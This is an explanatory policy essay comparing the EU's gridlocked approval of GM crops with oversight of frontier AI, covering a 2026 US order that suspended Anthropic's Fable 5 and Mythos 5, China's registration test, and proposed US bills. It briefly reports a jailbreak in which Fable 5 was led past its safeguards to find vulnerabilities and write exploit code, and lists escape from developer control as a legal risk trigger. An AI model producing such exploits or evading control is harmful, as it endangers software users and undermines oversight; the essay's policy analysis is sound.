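# Could a politicized approval gate like the EU's for GM crops form around frontier AI?

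## How did the EU's approval of genetically modified crops become political?

A genetically modified (GM) crop is a plant that scientists have genetically engineered, usually to survive a weedkiller or to produce a substance that kills insect pests. A genetically modified organism, or GMO, is any living thing altered in this way. In the European Union, a GM crop needs official approval before anyone can sell or grow it. The governments that vote on these approvals have repeatedly failed to agree, even when the EU's own scientists had found the crop as safe as an ordinary one.

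Since the late 2010s, writers on AI policy have wondered whether the same could happen to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The comparison depends on details that people often leave out of the European story. The EU never banned GM crops outright. It allows imports of dozens of them for food and animal feed, but its farmers grow almost none.

### What an approval gate is

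An approval gate is a rule that a company may not release a product until an authority has permitted it. Medicines go through one in most countries, but most software does not, and authorities step in after release if something goes wrong. The authority can err by approving a product that turns out to be harmful (a false approval), or by blocking a safe and useful one or delaying it so long that people lose much of the benefit (a false refusal).

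At many approval gates, experts assess a product and officials decide whether to approve it, so the decision can differ from the assessment. A gate is politicized when its decisions follow political positions rather than its assessors' findings. Gridlock is a lasting failure to decide for or against applications, so that they wait or a default rule settles them. A gate can be politicized without gridlock, as when a minister rejects every application on principle. Gridlock is more likely where there are many veto points, meaning people or bodies that can each block a decision.

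### The route of an application

Mühlböck and Tosun, two social scientists who studied the approval votes from 2004 to 2014, describe the approval procedure in an article for the London School of Economics. After a company applies, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific agency for food risks, reviews the possible harm to health and the environment. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a decision based on EFSA's opinion and submits the draft to a standing committee with a representative from each member state. If that committee reaches no result, an appeal committee votes, again with a representative from each state. (Until 2014, national ministers took this second vote.) If the appeal committee also reaches no result, the Commission decides.

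Both committees need a qualified majority to approve or reject a draft, which means at least 55% of the member states (15 of 27) with at least 65% of the EU's population. When neither side has a qualified majority, the official result is "no opinion".

Abstentions make that result likely, because an abstaining state still counts in the total. Suppose that 13 states vote for a crop, seven vote against and seven abstain. Supporters outnumber opponents almost two to one but are two votes short of the 15 they need, so the committee gives no opinion. If only the 20 votes cast counted, 11 would be enough, provided that the supporters also met the population test. Abstentions by large states matter even more because of that test. Germany, France and Italy have close to half of the EU's people between them, so when all three abstain, the other 24 states cannot reach the required 65% even if they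 all vote in favor. Wesseler, Smart and Blum, in *Authorising Genetically Engineered Crops*, found that these three were prominent among the states that kept crops from a majority between 2003 and 2015.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret an abstention. Wesseler, Smart and Blum count it as opposition, since only a vote in favour helps a crop to a majority. Mühlböck and Tosun call it a softer form of approval because it also prevents a majority against the crop, which the Commission then authorizes, and lets the abstaining government deny having decided anything. Both descriptions fit, and which one matters more depends on what the Commission does when the application returns to it.

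### Two files from 2024 to 2026

Bayer's maize NK603 tolerates the weedkiller glyphosate. The EU authorized it in 2015 for food, feed and other uses except growing, and Bayer applied to renew that authorization in March 2024. EFSA's panel adopted its opinion on 22 May 2025 and found no new hazard that would change its earlier favourable assessment. The European Commission's *Follow up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* describes the later steps, and a Commission document with the same title describes nearly the same sequence for BASF's maize T25.

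| Step | Maize NK603 | Maize T25 |
|---|---|---|
| Company applies for renewal | 11 March 2024 | 22 March 2024 |
| EFSA publishes a favourable opinion | 20 June 2025 | 8 August 2025 |
| Standing committee votes: no opinion | 14 October 2025 | 12 December 2025 |
| Appeal committee votes: no opinion | 28 November 2025 | 27 January 2026 |
| European Parliament objects | 16 December 2025 | 11 February 2026 |
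| Commission authorizes | 27 February 2026 | 10 March 2026 |

The Parliament has no vote in this procedure. It can object that the Commission is exceeding its powers, but the Commission can go ahead regardless. In its resolution *Genetically modified maize NK603* (2025), the Parliament complained that EFSA had not examined long-term toxicity or the combined effects of pesticide residues, that crops of this kind lead farmers to spray more, and that the Commission should not authorize anything that lacked a majority among the member states. The resolution records 74 such objections over the two previous parliamentary terms and 17 more since November 2024.

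Nobody commented on EFSA's opinions on either crop during the public consultation. Opponents had scientific objections, as the resolution shows, but they raised them in the Parliament, where a vote could not change the result, instead of in the consultation.

Statistical studies of the votes support this. Wesseler and colleagues analysed 61 ballots in the standing committee and 57 at the second stage using logistic regression, which estimates what makes a yes or a no more likely. The country casting the vote explained it best, and the crop's characteristics hardly mattered. Austria always voted against, while Finland and the Netherlands always voted for. This alone does not show that governments disregarded the science, because crops normally came to a vote with a favourable opinion from EFSA, and a government could have responded to that same finding in the same way every time. But Mühlböck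 and Tosun found that ministers were less likely to vote in favour if their publics worried more about GMOs, and more likely to vote against if they came from ecological parties. France's position changed with public opinion, and Ireland's with changes of government. These influences make the voting stage politicized by the definition above.

The last stage is harder to classify. *Commission's GM Review and Reform Proposal* (2015), a legal article, found no case in which the Commission had departed from EFSA's advice. The Commission believed that the law left it no choice, because the EU's General Court had held that an institution may reject scientific advice only on scientific evidence of equal standing, and EFSA has already gathered the available evidence. EFSA therefore ends up making the decision, although its role is advisory. The article disputes the Commission's reading of the law,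 arguing that the courts allow it broad discretion in food safety and that the GMO rules require it to weigh "other legitimate factors" such as the effects on farming practice and rural economies. National governments often cited such factors when they voted against a crop or abstained, but the Commission treated them as irrelevant.

### The events of 1996 to 1999

In the mid-1980s most Europeans did not know what genetic modification was, and before 1990 Europe had almost no rules on it. Environmental groups and the German Greens had raised objections for years without much effect.

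In March 1996, after years of official assurances that beef was safe, the British government acknowledged that mad cow disease, a fatal brain disease of cattle, had probably passed to people through beef. The first GM crops arrived on the European market that same year. News of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, followed in February 1997. Neither the disease nor the clone had anything to do with GM maize or soybeans, but a safety scare can turn opinion against an unrelated technology, as the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies social movements, noted in its history of GM food. The beef scare arguably damaged trust in the people who vouched for food safety, and GM crops also needed such assurances.

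Campaigners already had the name "Frankenfood" for genetically modified food, which an American professor of English had coined in a 1992 letter to *The New York Times*. Their objections, according to Último Segundo's *O que são alimentos editados geneticamente?* (2026), included allergies, antibiotic resistance, corporate control over farmers and the spread of modified genes to other plants. Only some of these were safety questions that a food agency could test.

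Between 1996 and 1999 opposition rose in nearly every EU country: from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, later found 63% of Europeans concerned about GMOs in food in 2005 and 27% in 2019, according to the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, writing for GeekWire in 2026. Opposition and concern are different measures, so the earlier and later figures can't be compared directly. Still, hostility was widespread by the turn of the century, and the later figures suggest it has since faded.

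Governments and supermarkets acted while public opinion was still shifting. In 1997 several countries banned GM crops that the EU had approved. From March 1998 to the spring of 1999, the big supermarket chains, under pressure from campaigners, took GM ingredients out of their products. Supermarkets have no formal say in approvals, but permission to sell a product is of little use if shops refuse to stock it. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg, which together had enough votes to hold up new approvals, declared that they would do so until the EU had stricter rules.

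No disaster set this off, and the protests were mostly small. But the campaigners had allies in office, with Green parties in several national governments, and each country could act alone. National bans left companies facing different rules in different countries, which gave them a reason to want common European rules. The strictest governments could then refuse any common rule weaker than their own. Etzioni dates the halt in new approvals from 1998 to 2004. During the halt, the EU wrote most of the GM law it still uses, including a 2001 directive on releasing GMOs into the environment and a 2003 regulation on GM food and feed. The member states continued to disagree in the new committees.

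### Imports and cultivation

The outcome after a "no opinion" depends on what the company wants permission for. For imports of a crop for food or feed, the Commission usually grants authorization in the end, as it did with NK603 and T25. The committees are gridlocked, but the default favours approval and the outcome follows the scientific advice. Politics mainly delays these authorizations. It has also led to complaints that the process is undemocratic, which the Commission has partly accepted. In July 2014, shortly before he became the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker told the Parliament that he did not want the Commission to be able to decide where a majority of states had not encouraged it to.

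In the dozen years after the new legislation, the EU authorized only one new GM crop for cultivation, the Amflora potato, according to *Commission's GM Review and Reform Proposal*, and the General Court annulled that decision in 2013. In February 2014, 19 member states opposed an application to grow maize 1507. They fell short of the qualified majority needed to reject it, so the file went back to the Commission, which could approve the crop only against the declared wishes of most governments. In such cases, the article reports, the Commission often returned files to EFSA or took no action on them. The courts have found long failures to decide unlawful, but a company that wins such a case still has to wait for the decision.

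An insect-resistant maize that the EU had approved before the freeze stayed legal to grow. Czech farmers began planting it in 2005, but the area gradually fell to zero, which iDNES.cz's *Jednodušší genetické úpravy rostlin dostaly v EU zelenou* attributes to the administrative burden. In 2018 European farmers grew GM crops on roughly 0.1 million hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

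The EU has tried several times to break the deadlock. A 2015 directive, which took five years to adopt, lets a member state ban the growing of an approved crop on its own territory. The hope was that governments able to opt out would stop voting against approval for the whole EU. Wesseler and colleagues doubted this, because at least two of Germany, France and Italy would have had to change their votes on cultivation, the most sensitive use. In April 2015 the Commission proposed a similar opt-out for the use of authorized GMOs in food and feed, which *Commission's GM Review and Reform Proposal* criticizes for leaving the approval procedure unchanged. In February 2017 the Commission proposed changing the voting rules in the appeal committee, among other things by no longer counting abstentions. The Parliament and the Council, in which the national governments sit, never adopted this proposal.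 The Commission withdrew it on 16 July 2025, shortly before the two maize files came to a vote under the old rule.

### The exemption for gene-edited plants

In 2026 the EU agreed on a large change that took some plants out of the approval procedure. New genomic techniques, chiefly gene editing, alter a plant's DNA at chosen points and in many cases add no gene from another species. The Commission proposed separate rules for plants made with these techniques in 2023. The member governments adopted their position on 21 April 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026), and the Parliament approved it on 17 June. According to the European Commission, the regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028. Until then, the old GMO rules still cover these plants.

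The EU's new law divides gene-edited plants into two categories, according to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026). NGT-1 plants have a limited number and type of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once an authority has verified that status, the law treats them much like ordinary plants, though seed bags must carry a label. NGT-2 plants have more extensive changes. They still need a risk assessment and an authorization, and member states may still ban farmers from growing them. A plant that tolerates weedkillers or makes a known insecticide cannot qualify as NGT-1, according to Mondaq's *EU Regulation On Gene-edited Plants Enters Into Force* (2026). Most GM crops on the market have these traits, including the ones the committees keep splitting over.

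Friends of the Earth accused the EU's decision-makers of putting the profits of a few biotechnology giants first, while Detlef Weigel of the Max Planck Institute for Biology told reporters that there was no convincing scientific reason to treat NGT-1 plants as classic GMOs. Governments agreed to exempt a whole class of new plants by the same kind of majority they had failed to reach on renewing permission for a maize already on the market. A general rule lets negotiators offer opponents concessions, such as excluding the most disliked traits, keeping organic farming free of the new plants and promising a study of patents. A committee voting on one company's maize has little to offer them. The exemption came almost thirty years after the first GM imports and left the old procedure unchanged for everything else.

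### The United States

American agencies handled GM crops mostly under existing laws on food, pesticides and plant pests, and no committee of states had to vote on each crop. Herbicide-tolerant soybeans covered 17% of the American soybean area in 1997 and 96% in 2025, according to Etzioni in GeekWire. The 2025 share was 92% for maize and 93% for cotton.

Americans who objected to GM food fought mainly over labels, state by state, for about a decade, and a federal labelling rule took effect only in January 2022. Researchers at Cornell University found that shoppers barely changed what they bought. Opponents had no vote at which they could stop a crop nationwide, and by the time they won a label, the crops were nearly everywhere.

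In *Prospects for Transatlantic Cooperation*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, blames the European law itself. It argues that the EU invented an arbitrary category, imposed special rules on it though no one had identified a special hazard, and so caused the general collapse of agricultural biotechnology in Europe. The paper is advocacy, and it leaves out problems that even defenders of GM crops such as Etzioni accept as real, including the overuse of herbicides and the concentration of the seed market. But ITIF is right that the legal category was important, because once the law required special permission for GM crops, opponents could contest a decision on every new product.

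### Comparisons with AI, and the conditions to test

In *Genetically Modified Organisms: A Precautionary Tale for AI Governance* (2019), Andrew Grotto describes genetic modification in terms that would fit AI almost word for word. In his account, the technology comes largely from American companies, and most scientists and policy elites consider it safe and very promising, but some commentators warn of planet-wide catastrophe and science fiction has long cast it as a villain.

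People who want AI development paused can take encouragement from the same events. A fairly small movement beat a rich industry without a catastrophe to point to, but it relied on the kind of government allies that the first AI protesters of 2023 largely lacked.

Etzioni expects resistance to AI-written text, like resistance to GM food, to start loud and decline slowly while the product ends up everywhere. He argues that people cannot tell the product from the alternative, that it is far cheaper, and that voluntary labels will satisfy the minority who still mind. But he is writing about what readers will accept, not about official permission to release a model. When politics is built into the voting, approval can stay blocked long after most people have stopped worrying. If the Eurobarometer figures are a fair guide, European concern about GM food had fallen by more than half by 2019, yet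 the EU's committees were still deadlocked in January 2026.

The GM case suggests eight conditions to look for in AI:

- A mandatory gate. EU law keeps a GM crop off the market until someone says yes, so delay alone is enough to keep it out.
- Many veto points. A crop had to get past two committees of national governments, national bans and, in practice, the supermarkets.
- Salient fear. Salience is how much an issue weighs with voters compared with other issues, and in the late 1990s GM food weighed enough for ministers to act on it.
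- Little visible benefit to consumers. GM food was at best slightly cheaper. Medical biotechnology, which offers patients something they can feel, has consistently had more public support, as the Sentience Institute observes.
- A weak or disliked industry. The seed companies were rich, but many Europeans saw them as foreign giants, and they may have been slow to organize in Europe.
- Expert findings that do not settle the dispute. EFSA could judge whether a maize was safe to eat. It had no answer to a government that disliked what the maize would do to farming. (What scientists think of GM food, and how far AI researchers agree among themselves, needs separate treatment.)
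- Officials whom people blame for approving. Governments abstained and left the Commission to sign, and the Commission's own president did not want the job.
- Products that can wait for years. Bayer's renewal took almost two years from application to decision, and at the end of it the maize was still worth selling.

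## Has any government already held back a frontier AI model?

In June 2026 the United States government issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw two frontier models for 18 days. While those models were offline, the government asked OpenAI to offer its newest model only to a small group of approved customers. No American law required either company to seek permission before a release. China, by contrast, has required companies since 2023 to register generative AI services before opening them to the public.

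### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that appear to seek help with hacking. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, as a margin of safety.

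In the weeks before Fable 5 launched, the US government's testers, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private groups tried to break its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that unblocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour.

Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a narrower one. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to the White House on Thursday 11 June, according to Politico reporting relayed in NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*.

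Officials and Anthropic give different accounts of the next day. Officials say they spent about 24 hours trying to persuade the company to take the model down voluntarily, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick among those involved. According to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, alleged that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the jailbreak as no serious risk and refused to fix it. In Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the "national security threat". Both accounts of the timing could be true, since long talks could have ended in a short ultimatum,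 but they conflict on whether anyone had shown Anthropic the problem and given it a real chance to respond.

Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. that Friday. It required Anthropic to obtain an export licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

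The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that a certain export needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually about particular buyers. Applying one to every foreigner in the world was unprecedented. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the letter the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

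The letter relied on two provisions, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach foreign military intelligence.

An ordinary export licence application also goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but an is-informed letter does not need their approval. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce's export-control office, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). Commerce could therefore cut off access to a model worldwide without those departments' approval.

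### How dangerous was Fable 5?

Anthropic defended Fable 5 by comparing it with models people could already use. Its staff gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models, and several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model they tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the report's one exploit demonstration. Anthropic was testing its own product, but dozens of outside security practitioners argued that the reported jailbreaks gave no unique hacking ability, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

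Officials held that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities, regardless of what other models could do. Kessler told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said assessment was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of Commerce, which tests frontier models. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The order may still be consistent with that assessment, since strong safeguards can have a weakness. But CAISI's findings are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether Lutnick followed or overruled his assessors.

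With GM crops, anyone can compare EFSA's opinions with the results of the votes, because both are public. The evidence that the American order was politicized is circumstantial. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label generally reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries, and a federal judge had put the label on hold, according to News Anyway (2026). Some observers suspected that the administration was singling the company out. Sacks denied any connection, and the request to OpenAI two weeks later makes simple retaliation less likely.

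Within days, Semafor reported another possible motive: officials feared Chinese access to Mythos, including attempts to copy it by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that the report relied on a single source and that Anthropic said nobody had raised the issue with the company.

Hoefer, a government relations strategist, also distinguished two standards for restricting a model. An official can ask whether the model adds to what an adversary could already do with other tools, or can restrict any model that has a sensitive capability, however common that capability is. Anthropic's comparison is close to a complete defence under the first standard, if its tests were sound, but is irrelevant under the second. Hoefer finds a serious case for each standard, since restricting what is already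 everywhere burdens American companies and denies an adversary little, but nobody can take a capability back once it has spread. He expects agencies to drift towards the broader standard because they can apply it by testing only the model in hand, whereas judging what a model adds requires current knowledge of every rival model in the world.

EFSA's method for GM crops is closer to the first standard, since it compares a modified plant with its ordinary counterpart. There was no agreed model to compare Fable 5 with. Anthropic compared it with models already on sale, but the order did not require the government to do the same.

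Commerce did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis when it acted, and most of what is known about the letter comes from Anthropic and the press. Amazon's report also stayed private, although Anthropic showed it to Katie Moussouris, a well-known security expert, according to the think tank CEPA. On 18 June, members of Congress wrote to ask Commerce which laws it was relying on and what facts supported a risk of military intelligence use (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether it had skipped the interagency and public notice process that comes before controls on an emerging technology. Kessler's testimony a month later addressed the interagency review but added nothing about the factual basis.

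### "Analyze and approve"

The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder who had reportedly taken over the negotiations from Amodei. He wrote that he had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. An annex listed more than 100 American companies and government agencies as those partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The letter did not mention Fable 5. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first because the government could name everyone who would use it.

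Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding, so approval left users with a somewhat less useful product. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models. In return, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026), Anthropic agreed to search for security risks and fix them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to help write standards for later models. Commerce kept the right to reassess the decision if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, according to Infostart's *Már bárki hozzáférhet a veszélyesnek ítélt mesterséges intelligenciákhoz is* (2026), which draws on a Reuters story.

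Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July. Although licence rules no longer restricted Mythos 5, Anthropic restored it only to the approved American organizations and said it was still coordinating with the government on access for other partners, including foreign ones.

Lutnick announced the decision on X, saying that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". That is unusual language for an export rule, because export controls govern who may receive an item and where it may go. A product that needs a licence for China can still be on sale in the United States. Here the two markets could not be separated, so a licence for foreigners became permission to sell to anyone. Officials examined the product, the company changed it, and a cabinet secretary announced that it had passed. Commerce had set up an approval gate for these two models three days after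 they went on sale.

Lutnick used a power designed for shipments to make a decision about a product. Congress had never given Commerce the job of approving AI models, so no statute told officials what to test for, how much risk was acceptable, how soon they had to answer or how a company could contest a refusal. Drug regulators have rules on all of these.

The legal basis is uncertain because it is debatable whether existing law treats foreign access to a model as an export. A model like Fable 5 normally stays on servers in the United States, and users abroad receive only its answers (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Anthropic complied but disagreed publicly. A legal challenge would be hard because the 2018 act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of government agencies.

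The method also depends on companies not knowing their users' nationality. Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to identify which of their staff were foreign nationals and which of their tools called the restricted models. A developer that could reliably verify nationality might respond to a similar order by cutting off only foreign nationals. That would still be a severe restriction, but it would no longer keep the model off the American market.

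### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary review

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners. It did so after the government asked it to, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). OpenAI said it was complying but that such oversight "should not become the long-term default", according to NDTV Profit (2026). Unlike Anthropic, which had lost a model already on the market, OpenAI limited access from the start, and none of the reports mention a licence requirement or a formal order. With Fable 5 offline at the time, a request was probably enough to get OpenAI to comply.

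President Trump had already ordered a more formal process on 2 June, a week before Anthropic's launch. His executive order told federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. A developer may give the government access up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early. CAISI is the natural reviewer because it already tests models under agreements with the major developers, though the White House's cyber office, the Treasury and the national security agencies also helped design the approach. The order set an August deadline for standard benchmarks of security risk. At the end of July the framework was reportedly close to final, but the review process, the definition of a frontier model and how voluntary the framework would be in practice were still undecided (Hess 2026, *White House reportedly approaches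 final framework for reviewing frontier models*).

The 30 days limit how early the government sees a model, but the developer can release it when they end, whatever the reviewers think. Under a voluntary scheme, officials cannot block a model by withholding a decision, as EU officials can with a GM crop.

The government has not defined what happens when a model does badly in an assessment. Hoefer observed in June that it had the means to assess models but had published no standard for which findings lead to which restrictions. At the July hearing, Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, questioned whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied, according to S&P Global, that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of developers who stay outside the framework, and that the industry now knows this. A developer deciding whether to volunteer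 will remember what happened to Fable 5. If it volunteers and the reviewers object, it can still release the model, but it risks another letter from Commerce.

How often that would happen depends on what counts as a failure. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could release anything new, because every safeguard in the industry has such weaknesses. It has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The proposal scores a jailbreak on four questions:

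- how far it takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much skill and effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easy the technique is to find

The scale reflects Anthropic's position, since a jailbreak that unlocks only capabilities already available in other models scores low on the first question. It could still give officials and companies a common measure, which they lacked in June. As drafted, it governs how developers respond to a jailbreak, and the government can restrict a model even if its jailbreak scores low.

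Both companies disliked the improvised approach, and Anthropic asked for a law instead. It said on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". But a law could also lead to gridlock, as the common European rules on GM crops did after they replaced a patchwork of national bans.

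### Registration in China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They require a company to complete a security assessment and register before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion. In practice, this covers most chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, decides on each application after its provincial office reviews it. A company may build a model and use it internally without registering.

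The review mostly covers a model's output. The measures forbid output that threatens state power or the socialist system, discriminates, or breaches privacy or intellectual property. A technical document of February 2024, which later became the basis of a national standard, set out a test based on these bans. It lists 31 kinds of risk and requires a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering them. The model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of at least 1,000 questions. It must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The latter sample includes questions about China's political system and history, so a developer cannot pass by making its model avoid politics.

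The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025, and has since added more. The first group opened to the public on 31 August 2023, about two weeks after the measures took effect. Later applicants have commonly waited several months. In July 2024 the *Financial Times* quoted an employee whose company had failed its first attempt, had not learned clearly why, and had asked other companies how they passed. The published totals leave out applicants that failed or gave up, so they cannot be used to calculate a pass rate.

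Even so, the system has registered hundreds of services using openly political criteria, and Chinese developers have kept releasing models that, according to Axios, rival Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The political test slows companies down and shapes their products, but they do not wait years for an answer.

China's assessment of AI models is itself political, whereas politics enters the EU's approval of GM crops when member states vote. A Chinese official who follows the test faithfully is already applying the government's position. Bayer can't alter a maize to win Austria's vote, but developers can train a model towards the Chinese government's position because there is only one.

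### Comparison with the gate for GM crops

| | EU, GM crops | US order of June 2026 | US voluntary review | China, registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Member states by vote, then the Commission | The Commerce Secretary | The developer, after government tests | The internet regulator |
| Evidence | A published EFSA opinion | An unpublished government assessment | Tests by government evaluators, with criteria unsettled in July 2026 | The company's security assessment and the model's answers |
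| Deadline | No firm end; one maize renewal took almost two years | None; lifted after 18 days | Access up to 30 days before release | None for the whole review; often several months |
| If officials do nothing | A new crop stays off the market | The models stay offline | The developer may release | The service stays closed to the public |
| Appeal | EU courts | Most court review excluded by statute | None, since there is no formal refusal | No special procedure in the measures |

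The American order and the Chinese system both leave the decision to a single authority. Lutnick needed no majority to impose the order or to lift it eighteen days later. That was faster than any of the European cases, but it is only one case, and it was settled in daily talks between a government and one of the world's most valuable private companies. A smaller developer might have waited longer. A single official can also refuse for as long as he likes, and the order had no end date.

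The US government acted quickly, but with almost none of the safeguards that make the European procedure fair. Bayer can read the opinion on its maize, follow the votes and go to court if the Commission never decides, whereas Anthropic received a letter that did not explain the specific concern. Foreign governments had no say, and European officials complained to Semafor about depending on decisions made in Washington.

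Critics in Congress want a more formal process. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee that questioned Kessler, objected to making policy through private letters to individual companies, and the letter of 18 June asked about the public notice and interagency process that Commerce appeared to have skipped. Publishing the criteria would make the gate more predictable without giving anyone new a veto. Requiring sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, however, would let each one hold up a model that the other two were ready to release.

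## Would the laws proposed in the United States create an approval gate?

The proposed laws mostly would not create an approval gate. The three leading proposals in Congress would let the federal government stop a dangerous model, but developers could release models without getting approval first. Congress had passed none of the three by early December 2026. Democrats won both chambers in November, and a Democrat is already rewriting the House bill.

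### What happens when nobody decides

The American laws and proposals use four designs, and some combine several:

- Permission before release. This is an approval gate like the EU's for GM crops. No current proposal clearly works this way, though a Senate bill from 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, comes close.
- A power to stop a release. The developer may go ahead, but an official or a judge can order it to withdraw the model. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a Senate draft and a bill that Anthropic has drafted all include such a power.
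- Mandatory outside audit. Independent examiners check the developer's safety practices. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both require this. The White House Accord of September 2026 includes outside auditors too, but it is voluntary.
- Disclosure only. The developer publishes its safety plans and reports serious incidents. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws of this kind.

The designs differ most when officials disagree or do nothing. A model that needs their permission stays off the market until they act, while a model they have to act to stop stays on sale. Audit and disclosure rules also let a model stay on sale, because the developer does not have to wait for anyone to approve the report.

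Requiring several departments to agree therefore has opposite effects under the two systems. If the Commerce, State and Defense departments must all approve a release, any one of them can keep a model off the market, but if they must all agree to a stop order, a single refusal allows the model to stay on sale.

A stop order can still turn into an approval gate, as the open-ended order against Anthropic did in June 2026. What happens by default therefore matters both before and after a stop order.

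### The House bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Every developer of such a model must publish a report on it before or at release and tell the government about serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, pay for a yearly outside audit and register with Commerce. The very largest must hire a licensed verifier to assess their safety continuously. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis from the Canary Institute, estimates that about five companies fall into this group.

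The provision that most resembles an approval gate bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The developer meets this requirement by filing the statement and paying a fee. The statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill assigns no one to accept or reject it.

The verifiers cannot block a release either. They judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks, and they report to Commerce at least every six months. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, but *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that the bill doesn't require the Secretary to act on the referral. Developers also have at least a year to hire a verifier after Commerce licenses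 the first one with capacity to take the work. If Commerce never licensed any, developers would never have to hire one and could keep releasing models.

The power to stop a model belongs to the Commerce Secretary alone. The Secretary may suspend or restrict a model's development, release or use inside the company if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

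- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, that the model commits without meaningful human oversight
- the model escaping the control of its developer or user

The Secretary can start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement. Normally the Secretary must first warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too immediate for that, the Secretary can skip the warning but must explain why in writing. The developer then has ten days to request a hearing, and Commerce has 30 days to hold it and rule. At the hearing, Commerce must share the information it relied on and show that the evidence is adequate.

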